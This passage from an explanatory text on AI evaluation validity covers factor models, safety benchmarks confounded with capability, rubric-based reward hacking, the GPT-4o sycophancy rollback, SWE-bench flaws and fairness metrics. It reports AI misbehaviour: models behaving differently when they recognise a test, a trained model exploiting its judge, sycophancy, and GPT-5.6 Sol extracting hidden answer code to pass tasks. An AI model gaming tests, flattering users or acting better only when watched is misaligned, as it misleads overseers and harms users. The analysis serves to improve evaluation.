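Each of the model's scores correlated most strongly with the matching survey answer, but the margins were tiny. For example, the score for rights correlated almost as strongly with the answer on explainability as with the one on rights. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina suggest that the scores may reflect how much a text emphasises such concerns in general.

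In 1959, psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske recommended measuring several properties by several methods and comparing all the correlations. If one judge's scores for clarity and correctness correlate at 0.75, but the judge's correctness scores correlate with advisers' correctness scores at only 0.40, the choice of judge probably affects the scores more than correctness does. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for language models in which the methods include different phrasings, languages and conversation lengths.

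The *latent factor model* expresses the same idea in mathematics. It extends the model of one hidden property to several:

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here $x$ lists a system's scores on $p$ tests, $f$ lists its values on $k$ hidden properties, and $e$ contains the errors. $L$ is a table with $p$ rows and $k$ columns. Each entry, called a *loading*, measures how strongly one property affects one test. Two honesty tests should have high loadings on honesty, and a mathematics test should have a low one.

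Suppose two honesty tests each have a loading of 0.3 on honesty and 0.7 on general capability, with all variables standardised and the two properties uncorrelated. The tests will correlate at $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 0.58$. Capability contributes 0.49 of that, even though the total could pass for decent convergent evidence. A pure capability test with a loading of 0.9 would correlate with each honesty test at 0.63, more strongly than they correlate with each other.

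### Factors that may only measure size

Evaluators usually don't know the loadings, so they estimate them from the scores of many models. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns, who also co-wrote the benchmark review, examined how this can go wrong. The data were the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 kinds of task, from counting objects to detecting sarcasm, in a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard.

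An ordinary factor model found one dominant factor, which explained 72% of the variation the tasks shared. The size of the AI models, measured by their number of parameters, accounted for about 47% of the variation in this factor. Kearns argues that the factor is a proxy for size and not a capability. Earlier analyses may have the same problem. In the study of 29 models that Wang and colleagues cite in support of three underlying abilities, the largest factor had a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

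Kearns's alternative treats model size as an influence on capabilities and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve. Kearns found three main factors, which explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. When Kearns used these factors to predict scores on a task left out of the analysis, the average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. A rival method that also combines benchmark scores had an error of 1.47, but the difference from Kearns's method was not statistically significant.

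The results support a warning about model size more strongly than they support the new statistical model. A version with the S-shaped curve but without size produced almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve seems to have split the dominant factor. A factor that follows size could also be a real general ability, since larger models may be better at most tasks. Even then, an evaluator who names the factor "reasoning" needs evidence that it differs from general benchmark performance.

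### Safety scores that track capability

Researchers found the same problem in safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (2024) combined models' results on capability benchmarks into a single general capability score and checked how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. Around half correlated strongly. The title refers to the risk that developers will present gains in capability as progress on safety.

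Measures of alignment, truthfulness and resistance to fixed adversarial inputs correlated strongly with capability. Truthfulness scores may rise with capability because a model that knows more makes fewer false statements, whether or not it is honest. Measures of bias and calibration correlated relatively weakly with it. For sycophancy and weaponisation risk the correlations were negative, so more capable models tended to do worse.

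A benchmark that correlates strongly with capability can still be useful. If more capable models really do resist more attacks, a buyer will want to know. But the score is then poor evidence that a developer has done anything for safety beyond building a more capable model. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures the property it names, because random scores would also have one.

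Later work suggests the problem persists. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) collected results on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlate more with capability benchmarks than with one another. For example, a refusal benchmark correlated at 0.50 with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and a bias benchmark correlated at 0.57 with a reasoning task that involves matching records.

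Attenuation could explain part of this pattern. Suppose a safety test with a reliability of 0.5 has a true correlation of 0.8 with both a second safety test, whose reliability is 0.7, and a capability test, whose reliability is 0.95. The observed correlations will be 0.47 and 0.55, so the first safety test will appear closer to capability even though the true correlations are equal. Safety benchmarks also cover different properties, and there is no reason why bias and refusal should correlate. The pattern is most worrying when two benchmarks claim to measure the same property.

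*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents by comparing their scores with behaviour in separate tests. General capability correlated at 0.60 with completing tasks but at −0.44 with safe behaviour in tests of misalignment, where an agent may act against the interests of the people it works for. A safety score that mostly reflected capability would therefore have tended to favour the models that behaved worse. The panels contained only about 20 models, but the difference between the two correlations was clearly distinguishable from zero.

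### Prediction of an outcome

The same audit examined AgentHarm, which measures whether agents carry out harmful requests. After adjustment for capability, its safety scores correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, but at only 0.13 with safe behaviour in the misalignment tests. AgentHarm therefore looks like a reasonable measure of whether agents refuse harmful requests, but the evidence that it measures their safety in general is weak.

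*Predictive validity* is evidence that a score predicts outcomes outside the test. For the authority, the outcome might be whether tenants who used a chatbot recovered their deposits or still had to call an adviser. The score fails if products that do well on it produce no better outcomes, or if a measure that is easier to obtain predicts the outcomes equally well. An evaluator should therefore compare the score's predictions with those from model size or a general benchmark, as Kearns did.

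Small samples often can't settle whether a score measures the property it names. R-Judge tests whether models can recognise risks in records of agents' actions. After adjustment for capability, one of its scores had a correlation of 0.37 with safe behaviour in the misalignment tests. With 20 models, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.7, so the score may predict that behaviour well or not at all. *Safety, or Just Capability?* also warns that wide intervals leave it unclear whether meaningful associations exist. An evaluator who finds no significant correlation with capability in such a small sample has not shown that her benchmark measures something other than capability.

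The outcome can be a poor measure too. A tenant may get excellent advice and still lose her deposit because she scratched the wall. But even an imperfect outcome can expose a mistake that all the judges share, as the exchange of contact details did for the speed dates.

### Stability across settings

A valid score should stay roughly the same when an irrelevant feature of the test changes. Pita describes studies in which GPT-4 tried to identify comments that express respect for authority. When it received a separate yes-or-no question for each moral category, it found only about 15% of the comments that people had put in the authority category. When it saw all the categories at once, it put far too many comments in that category. The error changed direction with the question format, which a small random error would not do. The same changes had little effect on the category for care and harm,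 so stability has to be checked for each property.

Rewording the instructions can also change how models compare. Sakhawat and colleagues cite work in which it reversed the ranking of models on measures of social bias. If two sensible phrasings put different models first, the evaluator should not publish a ranking from only one of them. Evaluators can also test models on new questions of the same kind. Models score significantly lower on fresh questions modelled on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because some of them were trained on the originals.

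A score also loses credibility if it stays the same when it should change. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, used this idea to test advice on questions with no known right answer. They asked six models whether a household should vote for a programme to improve water quality, at annual costs from \$20 to \$3,000. Economic theory does not give the correct price, but it predicts that fewer votes should be in favour as the cost rises, and that a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one it includes.

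In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even at \$3,000 a year for a household with an income of \$75,000. When an earlier test asked for the most the household should pay, the model's typical answers were between \$575 and \$1,650. The votes therefore did not measure a considered judgement of value. They may have reflected a habit of saying yes. Alexander and Kling had not yet tried reversing the order of the options.

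The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every theoretical test that the researchers could score. But their valuations were about four and six times the average from a survey of people. Alexander and Kling conclude that passing the tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but not that they are correct. A model could pass by recommending a fixed share of income, or because it had read about such surveys in training. Tests like these could still help with composite properties that have no answer key. For example, a helpfulness score should fall if someone deletes the paragraph that tells a tenant where to send her complaint, but not if someone changes her name.

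### Models that recognise a test

All these checks use behaviour during tests, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. This affects observable properties as much as composite ones. For example, an accurate count of refusals in a test can still misrepresent how often the model refuses in ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for models' ability to recognise tests, notes that models may behave well because they recognise a test, or badly because they infer that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

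Suppose an agent uses forbidden tools in 1% of tasks when it recognises a test and in 10% otherwise. If it recognises 60% of test tasks, the evaluator will observe a rate of $0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4.6\%$. If it mistakes only 5% of real tasks for tests, its rate on real tasks will be about 9.6%. Now suppose a new version recognises 90% of test tasks but is otherwise identical. Its measured rate will be 1.9%, and the developer may report a large improvement in safety although nothing has changed for users.

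There is good evidence that models carry the information they would need to do this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models. In every model, the classifier at the best layer distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance.

The figure does not show that the models behaved differently. The classifiers may also have picked up differences in format between the two sets of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, distinguishes between detecting a test, changing behaviour because of it, and reacting only to its format. It argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which of these the researchers measured.

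An evaluator can check whether signs of a test, such as an obviously fictional company name, affect a model's behaviour by running the same task with and without them. If the rate of forbidden tool use changes, the original figure applies only to tasks that look like tests. If the rate stays the same, she has ruled out only the signs she varied. Records from real use are a better check, but a new model has none until it is released.

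## What is lost when only observable proxies are scored

Suppose the housing authority replaces its helpfulness score with a script that checks each reply for four things: a cited law, a deadline, the name of an office to contact, and offensive words. These scores would be easy to produce and repeatable, but they could mislead the authority in four ways. The script would not measure some parts of helpfulness. The same words could mean different things in different replies. A chatbot could improve on one item by getting worse at something else. And once a developer trained a chatbot to score well, a high score could stop being good evidence that the chatbot is helpful.

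### Parts that no item covers

SWE-bench Verified shows how much a missing check can matter even when the other checks are good. Its 500 problems come from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads a problem description and writes a patch, and a script runs tests that the agent has not seen. The project's maintainers would also want to know whether the patch is readable and follows the project's conventions, which the tests don't measure.

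METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches by AI agents, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR estimates that they would have refused to merge roughly half of the patches that passed, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions.

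To make that allowance, METR gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided every model's merge rate by 0.68, which turned a raw rate of 34% into 50%. After this adjustment, merge rates still averaged about 24 percentage points below test pass rates.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor code quality, which the tests did not cover. They rejected others because the patch did not fix the problem or broke other code. Tests are supposed to catch those faults, so in these cases the evaluator needs better tests.

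The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

### Context that changes what a behaviour means

The same word can be an insult in one sentence and a plain description in another. A program that scores text for toxicity has to tell the two apart using patterns in its training data, and those patterns can be misleading. In 2021, two teams studied the effects of using such programs to make language models less toxic.

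Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Crowdworkers also judged the detoxified models' continuations worse for prompts in African-American English than for prompts in white-aligned English.

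Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled comments that all four methods relied on. Annotators who did not know African-American English often mistook it for toxic language. Many abusive comments also target minorities, so words for those groups appear unusually often in comments labelled toxic. A classifier trained on these labels learns to associate the words themselves with toxicity, and a model steered by the classifier avoids them.

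In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind filtered a model's training data with a toxicity classifier built for online comments. Their strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. When they also filtered the model's outputs, the share of harmless prompts for which the classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic fell from 44% to 1%.

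Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, as the classifier's scores indicated. But after strong filtering, they judged most of the outputs with very high toxicity scores to be harmless. Among outputs that scored above 0.5 after the strictest filtering of the training data, 30.2% contained the word "gay".

The original model predicted text about female and male actors almost equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Filtering also reduced performance more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English. A toxicity score would not measure any of this. If a developer trained the authority's chatbot this way, a tenant who asked whether her landlord could evict her for being gay might get a poor answer that still received the best possible toxicity score.

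Both teams used models that are tiny by current standards, so their figures do not apply to new systems. But the mechanism does not depend on model size, and it extends beyond language. For a similar reason, past healthcare costs were a poor proxy for medical need.

### Trade-offs that separate items do not show

Each item in a rubric may reward a real improvement, and a reply that satisfies all of them may still be bad. Suppose every legal point in a reply adds 1 to its value for the tenant, but length makes the reply harder to use. With $n$ points, let the value be

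$$V = n - 0.1n^2$$

Suppose a reply with five points has a value of 2.5 and a reply with ten has a value of zero. A rubric that awards one mark per point would give the second reply twice the score of the first. The loss in value comes from combining the points, even though no single point is wrong, and a simple sum leaves it out.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in a trained model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, using *reinforcement learning*, in which a scoring system gives each of the model's replies a reward and training makes the kinds of reply that earned high rewards more likely. The model answered medical questions that each had their own rubric, and a larger model checked which criteria each reply met.

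Three frontier models then compared replies from before and after training. They chose the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but the original model's reply on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that rewarded a reply for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that required the judge to check for errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. As training continued, replies became longer and made more factual claims, including more false ones.

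Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the weights and training again. The judges were language models, which may have penalised length more than a patient would. Still, the increase in false claims is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste.

Publishing a separate score for conciseness would reveal the trade-off, though someone would still have to weigh it against completeness.

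### Drift once a proxy is optimised

A proxy can also become less trustworthy because people use it to choose or train a system. Part of the reason is statistical. Suppose an output's proxy score $P$ is its true quality $T$ plus an error $E$, where quality and error are independent, normally distributed and centred on zero. The expected quality of an output that scores $p$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[T \mid P = p] = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_E^2}\,p$$

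If quality and error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an output that scores 3 on the proxy has an expected true quality of 1.5. A high score usually reflects both a good output and an error that raised the score, and in this case the two contribute equally on average. If the error variance were a quarter of the quality variance, the expected quality would be 2.4.

When an evaluator chooses from more candidates, the best-scoring output is better on average, but its score also overstates its quality by more. With both variances equal to 1, the best-scoring output out of ten will score about 2.2 on average and have a true quality of 1.1. The best out of 1,000 will score about 4.6 and have a true quality of 2.3.

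This effect alone does not make quality fall. Quality falls when the search also finds outputs that raise the score without being better. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that adds 10 to its score and nothing to its quality. The trick will appear among ten candidates only 1% of the time. Among 1,000 candidates, it will appear 63% of the time, and when it does, an output containing it will almost always have the highest score, despite being little better than average. Training can reduce quality more than one-off selection does, because each reward makes the trick more common in later outputs.

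Such drift got past several checks in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

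The thumbs data was one of several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's earlier *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

Before the launch, most of OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good. In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on real users, the small group who tried the new model seemed to like it. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, so the company had to choose between favourable results and an impression that nobody had measured. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. It has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems based on qualitative evidence, even when A/B tests look good.

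The episode is good evidence that users' clicks can fail to reveal a serious fault, since a user may like advice that harms her. It is weaker evidence for trusting experts over numbers. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI also gives no figures and does not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If this was common, their unease was a weak warning. A specific test for sycophancy might have settled the question before release.

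### Judgements hidden in pass-or-fail scores

The result of a software test depends on someone's decision about which solutions to accept, even though a pass or a fail looks like the simplest kind of observable property. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because the company's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem.

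They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one problem was to change how a tool draws diagrams. Its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that was not in the description, so a working solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functions that the description did not specify. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a patch that had fixed three.

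The audit covered problems that a model had found difficult, so 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, which is already 16.4% of the 500. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

In METR's study of maintainers, reviewers looked at patches that had failed the tests and found a valid one for only one of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's audit, because METR did not select problems for their difficulty, and an overly strict test does no harm if the patch is wrong anyway. Together, the studies suggest that the tests accepted many patches that maintainers would reject and, on a smaller number of problems, rejected patches that worked.

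A strict test can also reward the wrong thing. Every frontier model OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. A pass on such a problem may reflect memory as much as programming skill.

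Deciding whether a pass counts can change a result even more than a flawed test can. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

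| How cheating counts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, because the attempt is discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three rows use the same runs. METR usually counts cheating as a failure, which suits a claim about whether the model can solve tasks as intended. Counting it as a success would suit a claim about whether the model can pass the tests by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

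METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It concluded that the model was not much more capable than competing models, but it based this on other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, since the score alone could not have supported that conclusion.

### The case for proxies that people can inspect

Replacing proxies with overall judgements would not prevent drift. A thumbs-up is a user's overall verdict on a reply, and GPT-4o learned to give replies that got one. Developers have had the same problem with *reward models*, which are trained to imitate people's preferences and usually give each reply a single score. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites experiments in which training for a high score from such a model eventually lowered quality, as measured by a better reward model.

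An advantage of a visible proxy is that people can find out why it failed. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could read the tests and point to the function name that caused the problem. OpenAI then stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI later audited that benchmark too. A comparable fault would be much harder to find in a judge who only reports that one reply is better than another.

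This advantage depends on someone doing the audit. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after three experts reviewed each problem, and developers reported scores on it for about 18 months before the new audit appeared.

Researchers are also trying to repair rubrics that models have learned to exploit. *RubricArmor* proposes fixing rubric defects before training begins. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, so the model doesn't train against a fixed rubric.

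### Training against rubrics and against overall ratings

The most direct comparison of rubrics and plain ratings as rewards favours rubrics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Compared with training on the judge's plain rating from 1 to 10, the best rubric method improved results by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and by 7% on GPQA's science questions.

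The best method combined the two approaches by giving the judge a rubric for the question but asking for one overall rating. This worked better than adding up the criteria with fixed weights. A further experiment on 1,000 HealthBench conversations helps separate the benefit of the rubric from that of a reference answer.

| Judge's overall rating during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric, no reference answer | 23.9% |
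| No rubric, compared with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

The rubric added 8.1 percentage points when no reference answer was available and 4.2 when both methods used one. Giving the judge a reference answer but no rubric worked almost as well as giving it a rubric written without a reference answer.

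HealthBench also grades replies against physician-written rubrics, so it may favour models that learned to satisfy rubrics. GPQA does not have this problem because its questions are multiple choice, and the gain on GPQA was much smaller.

The later study by Mahmoud and colleagues, which shares three authors with Gunjal and colleagues, gives reason for more caution. When GPT-4o-mini judged each criterion, the model in training learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Early in training on medical questions, the three frontier judges unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a stronger judge in training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

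With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, HealthBench scores peaked at step 200 of training and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while the training score kept rising. With the stronger judge, HealthBench scores improved until the end. The most common grading mistake, in about a third of cases, was to give credit for a criterion with two requirements when the reply met only one. Splitting such criteria would presumably help, but it would not reduce the preference for long and complete replies, which appeared even with the stronger judge.

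Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on overall ratings, so their results do not show that doing so would have worked better. They trained each version only once, and another run might give somewhat different figures. A fairer test would be to train the same model both ways with an equally strong judge and have doctors compare the replies without seeing a rubric.

Until someone runs that test, a developer who trains against a rubric can at least watch for drift, and *Rubric Dropout* describes one way to do it. Every 20 steps, two judges score the model's replies to questions unlike those in training. One supplies the reward, and the other is a stronger model from a different developer that plays no part in training. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's level off or fall, the model is probably learning to raise the first judge's scores without improving its replies.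 The two judges may share some biases, so people should also read a sample of the replies.

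## Worked case: fairness

Suppose the housing authority wants to assure tenants that its two AI systems treat them fairly, whatever their ethnic background. One is a classifier that reads rent records and flags tenants who seem likely to lose their homes, so that an adviser can phone them. The other is a chatbot that answers tenants' questions. Fairness is hard to assess even for the classifier, which outputs only a yes or a no. An evaluator can count these outputs in several ways, and she usually can't make all the counts equal across ethnic groups.

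### Which rates to equalise

The evaluator runs the classifier on records from a year before anyone made such calls, so she knows which tenants went on to lose their homes. She then compares two groups, A and B. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines the usual criteria for tools that predict whether defendants will reoffend. Applied to tenants, they are:

- *Statistical parity*, or equal selection rates. The classifier flags the same share of each group.
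- *Error rate balance*, or equal error rates. The false positive rate is the share of tenants flagged among those who kept their homes. The false negative rate is the share missed among those who lost them.
- *Predictive parity*, or equal precision. Precision is the share of flagged tenants who did lose their homes.

Chouldechova considers statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require it, but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. The authority may also find it hard to justify for tenants, because if one group faces eviction more often, an adviser should presumably phone more of its members.

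### Why the criteria conflict

Let $p$ be a group's *base rate*, here the share of its members who lose their homes. In a group of $N$ tenants, the classifier correctly flags $pN(1-\text{FNR})$ of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If its precision is PPV (positive predictive value), it also makes $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong flags for every correct one. Dividing the wrong flags by the $(1-p)N$ tenants who kept their homes gives the false positive rate:

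$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and false negative rate, only the first fraction, which depends on the base rate, can differ between them. Suppose each group has 1,000 tenants, a precision of 0.8, and a false negative rate of 0.2.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lost their homes | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
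| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Kept their homes | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The evaluator could raise group B's false positive rate to 0.20 by flagging another 120 of its tenants who don't need a call. Precision in group B would then fall to 160 out of 320, or 0.5. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

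Scores on a continuous scale have the same problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example of two groups with base rates of 50% and 30% and a *calibrated* score, meaning that a score of 0.4 corresponds to a 40% probability in either group. With a cut-off of 0.5 for both groups, precision is similar (73.1% and 68.5%), but the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's cut-off to 0.3 makes both of its error rates nearly equal to the first group's but reduces its precision to about 54%. A person with a score of 0.4 is then flagged in the second group but not in the first.

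### What the conflict says about fairness

Chouldechova's relation helps explain a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants. ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that high-risk ratings were about equally precise for both groups. The data supported both statements. In the Florida county that ProPublica studied, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants.

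When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect classifier therefore cannot meet a definition of fairness that demands both equal precision and equal error rates. An authority that wrote all these demands into a contract would have to reject every product. This result does not rule out other definitions of fairness or excuse every gap. A classifier's gaps can be much larger than the differing base rates require, and the authority may be able to accept small gaps in several rates.

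The algebra also does not determine which rate matters most, since that depends on what happens to the people a system flags. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and analyses a simple policy that gives everyone rated high-risk a longer penalty. Under this policy, the average penalty for people who did not reoffend differs between two groups by the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Suppose a landlord used the authority's classifier to turn applicants away, and each refusal added 40 days to an applicant's search. With the rates in the table, applicants in group A who would have kept their homes would search for an average of 6 days longer than those in group B.

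When the authority uses the classifier, a wrong flag leads to one unnecessary phone call, but a tenant whom the classifier misses may lose her home. False negatives therefore matter most in this use. The two uses need different fairness criteria even though the classifier and its outputs are identical.

A rate can also improve without anyone being better off. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues against treating a group's false positive rate as a measure of its well-being. Suppose courts detain 200 of 1,000 black defendants who would not have reoffended, a false positive rate of 20%. If the police then arrest another 1,000 people who pose no risk, and the courts release all of them, the rate falls to 10% even though the same 200 people are still in jail. Worse predictions can also lower the rate, by detaining some low-risk defendants in place of riskier ones.

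### When the recorded outcome is a proxy

Calculating any of these rates means treating the recorded outcome as the truth. The healthcare algorithm that chose patients by predicted cost shows how this can go wrong. A large teaching hospital automatically considered patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile for a programme of extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients there with their medical records as well as their costs.

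The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost, because patients with the same score went on to cost about the same whatever their race. But it looked unfair when judged by health, since black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This gap arose because black patients cost about \$1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of conditions.

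The researchers estimated the effect in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the proportion of patients above the cut-off who were black from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models on the same data and changed only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The second comparison better shows what a developer could achieve by changing the target, because a real model has to predict illness, while the simulation sorted patients by illness that was already known. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined health and cost, the excess of illness among black patients at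 a given score fell by 84%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so people with poor access to care may be sicker than their records indicate. The study shows that this target was still much better than cost, which is enough reason to reject cost as the target.

The housing authority could make a similar mistake by defining the loss of a home as an eviction order in court records, because some tenants leave under pressure before a case reaches court. By court records alone, the classifier's false negative rate was 20% in both groups. Suppose a survey finds 25 more tenants in group A and 100 more in group B who lost their homes without a court order, and the classifier flagged none of them. With these tenants included, the classifier missed 125 of the 525 tenants who lost their homes in group A, or 24%, and 140 of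 the 300 in group B, or 47%.

### What generated text distributes

The chatbot has no single yes or no to count, and a reply can treat someone unfairly through its tone, its content or its omissions. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, propose a definition that an evaluator can fill in for each system. She has to specify three things:

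1. *The harm or benefit.* This might be a legally correct answer, or an insult.
2. *The morally arbitrary factors*, which should make no difference to who gets it, such as ethnic background or, in many settings, dialect.
3. *The morally decisive factors*, which can justify different treatment, such as a tenant's need for urgent help.

Let $b$ be the benefit, $s$ and $s'$ any two values of the arbitrary factors, and $d$ the level of the decisive ones. A system is fair under their condition if

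$$F(b \mid s, d) = F(b \mid s', d)$$

for every $d$, where $F$ is the distribution of the benefit. Among people with the same claim to help, in other words, group membership should not change anyone's prospects.

The definition also clarifies the disagreement over classifiers. When the benefit is a phone call, the definition requires equal selection rates if nothing justifies treating tenants differently. If whether a tenant will lose her home justifies different treatment, it requires equal error rates. People who disagree about which criterion to use may therefore agree about the arithmetic but disagree about what entitles a tenant to a call.

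Truong and colleagues use the framework to compare three published measures of stereotyping. The first counts words that mark a group as different from an unstated norm. The second changes one detail of a prompt, such as a person's occupation, and compares how positive the continuations are. The third scores the words in a reply for emotions such as joy and fear, using a dictionary of words that psychologists rated. The three scales can't be converted into one another, and none has a threshold for an unfair result. All three measures also assume that no factor justifies a difference. That is doubtful for occupation, because a story about a funeral director may reasonably be sadder than one about a baker. A sentiment classifier can also miss patronising praise, which is demeaning despite its positive tone.

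The paper claims that following its framework would have prevented such problems, but it doesn't test this by having evaluators build new measures with and without the framework. The framework also leaves the hardest decisions to the evaluator. For example, a paid subscription might justify better service, but poorer tenants are less likely to have one. Truong and colleagues suggest setting a threshold for how much of that correlation to accept, but choosing the threshold requires another value judgement.

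Most existing fairness measures do not assess what happens to people. Of the 791 measures collected by Rismani and colleagues, 367 concerned fairness, and 87.5% of those assessed the model or its output. A measure of output can show that two tenants received different advice, but not that one of them then missed a deadline.

### Short bias tests and realistic tasks

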